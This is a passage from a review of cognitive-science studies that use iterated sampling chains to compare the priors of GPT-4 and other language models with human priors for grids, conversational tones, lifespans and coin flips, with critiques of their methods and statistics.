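On all three measures, the grids were simpler in the mixed chains, and GPT-4's grids were more complex than people's. Adding words simplified people's grids more than GPT-4's. This difference was clear for predictability from neighbours (p < 0.001) and entropy (p = 0.005), but only just significant for program length (p = 0.044). People's most common grids in the mixed chains, such as checkerboards, stripes and squares, were easy to name, while those in the image-only chains were harder to describe. GPT-4's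 common grids were easy to describe in both conditions.

The researchers also tried to predict each grid's complexity from a description of it. They used a separate language model to turn each description into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, then fitted a regression to those numbers. The predictions were better for GPT-4's grids than for people's, and better for mixed chains than for image-only ones. Kumar and colleagues infer that GPT-4's visual representations are closer to language than people's are. They suggest this may come from training on images paired with captions, whereas human vision evolved to guide movement long before anyone described what they saw.

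The main weakness of this inference is that people and GPT-4 did different tasks in the image-only chains. People had to remember a grid they could no longer see. GPT-4 had the image available while it answered, and the prompt told it to print the grid as 1s and 0s and to "be as accurate as possible". A participant who followed these instructions perfectly would copy the first grid ten times and reveal nothing about their expectations.

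In both conditions, GPT-4's grids changed more from one step to the next than people's did. Kumar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may rely more on language than people do, but it may simply have been bad at reading grids. Some of its misreadings may have been biased by its expectations, as people's memory errors are. Others could have come from losing its place in a row, which would misplace tiles at random and keep the grids complex.

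Ten steps may also be too few for the chains to settle. The theory is about where a chain settles, and chains that lose more detail at each step settle sooner. A short description of 49 tiles loses a lot of detail, so the mixed chains could have reached simple grids sooner than the image-only chains even if both would eventually settle in the same place. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains would help rule this out.

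Their results on speed are also inconsistent. They write that adding words made the chains move faster for both people and GPT-4, but the test statistics have opposite signs (t = 4.05 for people and t = −7.01 for GPT-4), which would mean that words slowed GPT-4 down. More likely, they subtracted the two conditions in a different order for GPT-4. In a separate test, GPT-4's lead over people had a larger statistic with words (10.87) than without (6.97), which would be odd if words had sped people up and slowed GPT-4 down. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the statistic depends on how much the chains vary as well as on the size of the lead.

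GPT-4 also repeated itself much more than people did. Of about 1,000 grids in one condition, one appeared 224 times and another 172 times, while no grid appeared more than 19 times in either human condition. Kumar and colleagues note that the human chains pass through many people, whose answers vary more than one model's.

### Naming a tone and writing a sentence

The third study was about social meaning, not sensory perception. In *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs*, Huang, van Rijn and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare how people and GPT-4 understand tones such as "polite" or "apologetic" without choosing the tones or example sentences themselves. Marjieh was one of the five authors. The experiment used only text, so GPT-4's lack of sight and hearing was not a disadvantage.

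Each chain alternated between two tasks. One participant read a sentence and named its tone with an adjective, and the next read only the adjective and wrote a sentence in that tone. For example, someone might describe the tone of "What fascinating mysteries lie ahead?" as curious, and the next person would write a new curious sentence. In theory, such a chain draws tones and sentences in proportion to how strongly participants associate them. Huang and colleagues ran 90 chains of 100 steps with 955 people in the United Kingdom, which produced 4,500 sentences and 4,500 tones, and collected the same number of each from GPT-4.

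GPT-4 used a much narrower range of tones than people did. The entropy of its answers was 3.10 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 9 tones, while the entropy of people's answers was 5.48 bits, equivalent to about 45. "Excited" made up 24.7% of GPT-4's answers but only 2.8% of people's. People's most common tone, "grateful", made up 4.0% of their answers. Tone frequencies in the two sets correlated at only 0.39.

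Some of this narrowness probably comes from the setup. The human answers came from hundreds of people, while GPT-4's came from one model at a temperature of 0.8, which favours its most likely answers. The instructions also differed. People were not allowed to use the name of the tone in their sentence, and software rejected answers that did. GPT-4's prompts contained no such rule, and Huang and colleagues describe the software check only for the human experiment. Without such a check, GPT-4 can respond to "excited" by writing that it is excited about something, label that sentence "excited", and then repeat the process. This may well have happened, since the researchers found many near-identical GPT-4 sentences, for example about being excited to go to Disneyland.

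The human answers may not be entirely independent of AI either, because the instructions included sample sentences and tones that ChatGPT had written. Each participant saw examples picked at random from a pool of 50, which should limit the influence of any one example but not of ChatGPT's general style.

Huang and colleagues then took 40 common tones and 80 sentences from the chains. People had written half of the sentences and GPT-4 the other half. GPT-4 and another 275 people rated how strongly each sentence expressed each tone, and the researchers counted two tones as similar if they scored high on the same sentences. The resulting similarities correlated at 0.81 between people and GPT-4, so the two largely agreed about how tones relate to each other, even though they used them with very different frequencies.

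GPT-4's agreement with people varied by tone. Its ratings of the 80 sentences correlated with people's at 0.89 for "joyful", compared with 0.46 for "apologetic" and 0.30 for "proud". A map made with multidimensional scaling suggested that "proud" is a more neutral word for GPT-4 than for people. The researchers also asked 71 people to rate directly how similar pairs of tones were. These ratings were less reliable than the similarities calculated from sentences (0.65 against 0.94), but the two methods agreed fairly well (correlation 0.76).

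Because people and GPT-4 had rated the same tones, Huang and colleagues could also test methods that match two sets of similarities without using the labels. One was Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which Kawakita and colleagues had used to compare colours. It recovered the known similarities between human and GPT-4 tones with a correlation of 0.54, while a method designed for matching words across languages reached 0.81. A poor match can therefore result from the matching method. This is a reason for some caution about GPT-3.5's 11.8% in the colour study, although a result for 40 tones may not apply to 93 colours.

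## Does a chain reveal a model's prior? The argument from 2024 to 2026

In theory, a sampling chain ends at the prior only if each participant follows Bayes' rule and draws answers at random from the posterior; otherwise it ends somewhere else. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, made the best case that GPT-4 comes close enough to these conditions for the method to work. They ran iterated learning with GPT-4 on tasks psychologists had already used with people, so they could compare the results with human priors. They call the method iterated in-context learning because GPT-4 learns only from the prompt, with its weights fixed.

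### Lifespans, films and proteins

Each step of the lifespan chain prompts GPT-4 for the age a random man of a given age might reach. In Zhu and Griffiths's illustrative example, the first man is 20 and GPT-4 answers 65. A program then picks a random age between 1 and 65, gets 51, and prompts GPT-4 about a 51-year-old. GPT-4 answers 78, the program picks 32 from between 1 and 78, and GPT-4 answers 89. Each prompt contains only the current age, so earlier answers affect later ones only through that number.

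The random pick represents meeting a man at a random moment in his life. Someone who assumes this rules out every lifespan h below the man's current age and weights the rest by p(h)/h, where p(h) is the prior. The weight is divided by h because a man who lives to 90 spends a smaller share of his life at any one age than a man who lives to 60. If GPT-4 draws its answers from the resulting posterior, the distribution of answers in the chain converges to p(h).

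However, GPT-4 may answer as an actuary would, by considering all men who survive to the given age, without dividing by h. A chain of such answers converges to a distribution proportional to h × p(h), which gives too much weight to long lives. If half of all men died at 40 and half at 80, two-thirds of the chain's answers would be 80. The error is small for real lifespans, most of which are fairly close together, but could be large for quantities that vary more.

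Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, with GPT-4's temperature at 1. Besides lifespans, they asked about film earnings, film running times, poem lengths, cake baking times and pharaohs' reigns. For all six, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's. The full distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate but GPT-4 does not. The researchers made these comparisons by eye because they had only published graphs of the human results.

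Their causal task allowed a better test. Each prompt gave GPT-4 the number of DNA fragments, out of 16, that had a gene switched on without a certain protein, and the number out of 16 that did with it. GPT-4 predicted the results for 100 new fragments in each condition, and the program used its answers to simulate the data for the next prompt. Zhu and Griffiths took the answers at the twelfth step as GPT-4's prior. They then asked GPT-4 separate questions with other sample sizes and calculated what a Bayesian with that prior would answer.

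For proteins that switch the gene on, the answers calculated from the recovered prior correlated with GPT-4's at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, and the typical error was 0.19 instead of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. For proteins that switch it off, the correlation was 0.79 instead of 0.72, but the error was slightly worse, at 0.27 instead of 0.26. The recovered prior did better on three of the four measures, mostly by a small margin. This is still useful evidence because it connects the chain to answers that GPT-4 gave outside it. If the result carries over to colours, which is an inference, a chain for "lavender" would produce each colour with about the probability that GPT-4 assigns to it.

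### A coin that always lands heads

In the coin task, GPT-4 is given the number of heads in ten flips and predicts the number in 100 more. The program divides the answer by 100 and uses the result as the probability of heads for ten new flips. After 12 steps, most of GPT-4's estimates were close to 0 or 1, forming a U-shaped distribution similar to the one found in people. If this distribution is GPT-4's prior, it assigns most of the probability to coins that land on one side almost every time.

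Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model always answers with the proportion it has just read, instead of sampling from a posterior. After six heads in ten flips, it predicts 60. The next ten flips might give seven heads, and it then predicts 70. Nothing pulls the chain back towards the middle. If all ten flips ever come up heads, the model predicts 100, and every later flip is heads. The chain gets stuck at zero in the same way.

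If each new estimate simply repeats the proportion of heads in the last ten flips, many chains soon get stuck at 0 or 1. Let h be the current estimate. Then h(1 − h) is 0.25 when h is one half and 0 when h is 0 or 1, and each round of ten flips multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/10. For chains that start at 0.5, the expected value of h(1 − h) after 12 steps is 0.25 × 0.9¹², or about 0.07, and roughly six in ten chains are already stuck at one end. A Bayesian who considered every bias equally likely and sampled from the posterior would instead end with an even spread of estimates, for which h(1 − h) averages 0.17. A model with no prior about coins would therefore produce the reported U-shape if it simply repeated proportions. People would too, so the resemblance between GPT-4 and people is weak evidence that they share a prior.

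Zhu and Griffiths list the coin chains as converging after one step, although they also describe the estimates as moving gradually towards the ends of the range. This mismatch is probably due to their use of the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the answers at one step tend to be higher than those at another, so it can miss answers that spread out equally in both directions.

Cui and Yu's remedy is to start chains from different places and compare where they end. If a chain samples from the prior, where it ends should not depend on where it started. If a model repeats proportions, the starting point still matters, because the share of its chains that end at 1 equals the starting proportion. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but they show one final distribution for all of them rather than one for each starting value.

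Cui and Yu tried this on six models at a temperature of 1, starting from every number of heads between 0 and 10.

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | At 0 or 1 | Yes, as the arithmetic predicts |
| GPT-4o | Nearly always at 1 | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mostly at 0 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around 0.5 | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Around 0.5 | No |
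| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly at low values | No |

A chain can end in the same place wherever it starts and still not reveal a model's prior. GPT-4o's chains did this, but Cui and Yu do not conclude that the model believes coins always land heads. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave a heads rate of 0 but not a rate of 1. They suggest that its answers were otherwise nearly deterministic.

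Even the sensible-looking results for the Claude models could come from fixed answers. Suppose a model considers every bias equally likely and always reports the average of its posterior, (heads + 1)/12. Its chains would form a hump around 0.5 from any start, with a standard deviation of 0.22, whereas its actual prior is flat, with a standard deviation of 0.29. A chain has not revealed the prior if its end depends on its start, and it may have the wrong shape even when its end does not.

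Cui and Yu also repeated the lifespan task, and all six models' chains ended in much the same place wherever they started. They conclude that the models were sampling. However, their main alternative was a model that gives the man's present age as his lifespan, which is easy to rule out. A model that answered 80 for every man under 70, and a little more for older men, would also produce chains that end in much the same place from any start, without sampling. Cui and Yu tested only these two tasks and did not include GPT-4 Turbo, the model Zhu and Griffiths had used.

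The implications for colours and grids are inferences. In the coin task, the simulated flips keep the chain moving even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A Gibbs chain for colours has no such outside source of randomness. If GPT-4 always gave the same lightness for a given hue and saturation, the chain would settle on a single colour or a repeating loop. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that keeps reprocessing its own text typically reaches a fixed point or a short cycle if it always picks the most likely next word. GPT-4's colour answers did vary, but if they varied less than its posterior, the chain would make GPT-4 look more certain than it is. A two-option chain would stay close to the model's preferred colour if the model always chose the better option, as a slider chain does when people make little error.

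If GPT-4 was just copying in the image-only grid chains, its random copying errors would drive those chains much as the flips drive the coin chains. A simple check would be to start some of the grid chains from stripes or checkerboards instead of random grids.

### Updating correctly and answering at random

The theory requires a model both to update correctly and to sample, and a model can do either without the other. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that models update well in simple cases. They measured the probabilities that open models gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads when the prompt listed no flips. As the prompt listed more flips, the probabilities moved broadly as Bayes' rule requires, although recent flips counted for more than earlier ones. This supports Zhu and Griffiths's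 assumption about updating, but does not show that a model asked for a single estimate draws it from the posterior.

Models do worse on harder problems. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior over eight invented types of protein and told them exactly how likely each experimental result was for each type. Models that had to answer immediately were far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. When they could reason first, the best models almost matched it. The chains for coins and lifespans told the model to give a single value and nothing else, which is closer to the immediate-answer condition. But reasoning might not make a chain reveal the prior, because a model that worked out the posterior perfectly could still report its average every time instead of sampling from it.

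Filbry and colleagues also looked for contradictions, such as probabilities for all possible outcomes that don't add up to one. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other more than half the time for almost every model and rule they tested. When they asked the questions within one conversation, Gemma-4-31B's answers contradicted each other in only one of 30 cases. Each question in a chain for colours comes in a fresh prompt, and this suggests that the chain's steps may not all reflect the same prior.

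In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick numbers at random, with each request in a separate call. The models strongly preferred certain numbers, such as 7 and 42, and changing the temperature did not fix this. Much of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When Qwen3-8B had to choose a digit immediately, it gave one digit a 66% probability, while the version without that training gave no digit more than 14%.

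The random-digit result applies to the colour chains only by inference, because estimating a colour is a different task. But GPT-4, an assistant, also gave its colours as numbers, so some of the pattern in them could reflect a bias toward certain numbers. One sign of this would be the same hue or lightness value appearing too often for unrelated objects.

### Answers that fit no single distribution

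Using a Gibbs chain assumes that all of a model's answers come from one joint distribution. Suppose GPT-4's choice of lightness depends on the hue, but its choice of hue is the same whatever the lightness. No joint distribution can produce both patterns, because if lightness depends on hue then hue also depends on lightness. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, explain that such a chain still settles on one stationary distribution if every answer always has some chance of occurring. They describe this distribution as a compromise among the model's separate answers, and it can change with the order in which the chain updates its variables.

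They argue that it is still better than what the model produces directly. They had two models judge whether proposed answers to questions were true, either by writing all the judgments in one pass, in random order, or by starting from a set of judgments and repeatedly revising one in light of the others. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct judgments when the models considered 64 answers together:

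| Task | Model | One pass | Gibbs chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 | 74.4 |
| TruthfulQA | OLMo-3-32B | 70.6 | 77.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2 | 88.8 |
| GSM8K | OLMo-3-32B | 80.3 | 86.9 |

With only four answers at a time, OLMo did slightly worse on TruthfulQA with the chain (66.4% compared with 68.0%). The results suggest that chains make a large set of beliefs more consistent, since consistency should help a model catch its mistakes. But accuracy measures this only indirectly, because a chain could recover a model's expectations perfectly and still score badly if those expectations were wrong.

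Choi and colleagues also designed a chain for models that give fixed answers. The program proposes a new value and picks a random price between $0 and $100 for a bet that pays $100 if the new value is more plausible than the old one. A model that is 75% sure should take the bet at any price below $75, so it accepts the new value three times out of four. All the randomness comes from the price. However, the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B seemed to accept bets at random, and using a larger model that reasoned first only partly solved the problem.

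One can infer that a Gibbs chain for colours might settle on a compromise that matches none of GPT-4's separate answers. The 2024 colour study gives some reason to suspect this. If GPT-4 were consistent and sampled as the theory requires, the Gibbs and two-option chains should have settled on the same colours, and so been equally close to people's. For lavender, though, the two-option chains came clearly closer. The gap could also have arisen because the chains had not yet settled, and running the Gibbs chain in several update orders would help distinguish the two explanations. The same doubt applies to chains that alternate between grids and descriptions, because GPT-4's descriptions of grids may not match the grids it draws from descriptions.

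### A prior without a chain

Griffiths has since worked on a method that avoids chains. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) calculate a prior from the probabilities a model gives to a fixed list of answers. They do not assume that the model is Bayesian. Their prior summarizes the model's tendencies and need not correspond to anything inside it.

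For each prompt, they take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability to that of a reference answer. They treat this log ratio as the sum of the evidence in the prompt, noise, and a constant that reflects the prior. The prompts in their experiments contain no evidence either way, so the estimated constant is essentially the average log ratio over all prompts, pulled slightly towards zero.

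In one experiment, they showed three small open models random strings of letters and asked how many places along the alphabet someone had shifted each letter to encode a message. The strings contained no message, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible, but each model favoured different ones. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single small shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3.

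They also used social bias test questions that can't be answered from the information given. Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores on disability and religion, but for different reasons. On religion, it gave most of its probability to "unknown" and leaned towards the stereotype with the rest. On disability, it gave "unknown" little probability and guessed too often.

A researcher could presumably do the same for one dimension of colour, by reading the probability the model gives to each of the 361 possible hues for "lavender". This would show how uncertain the model is without relying on it to sample. But the prompts in a colour chain also include values for saturation and lightness, which count as evidence, and Cheng and colleagues have not yet tested their method on prompts with evidence. Listing every answer also becomes impractical for whole stimuli. The colour scale in the 2024 study has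 about 3.7 million combinations of hue, saturation and lightness, and a 7-by-7 grid of two colours has about 563 trillion possible patterns, so researchers would still need to sample them.
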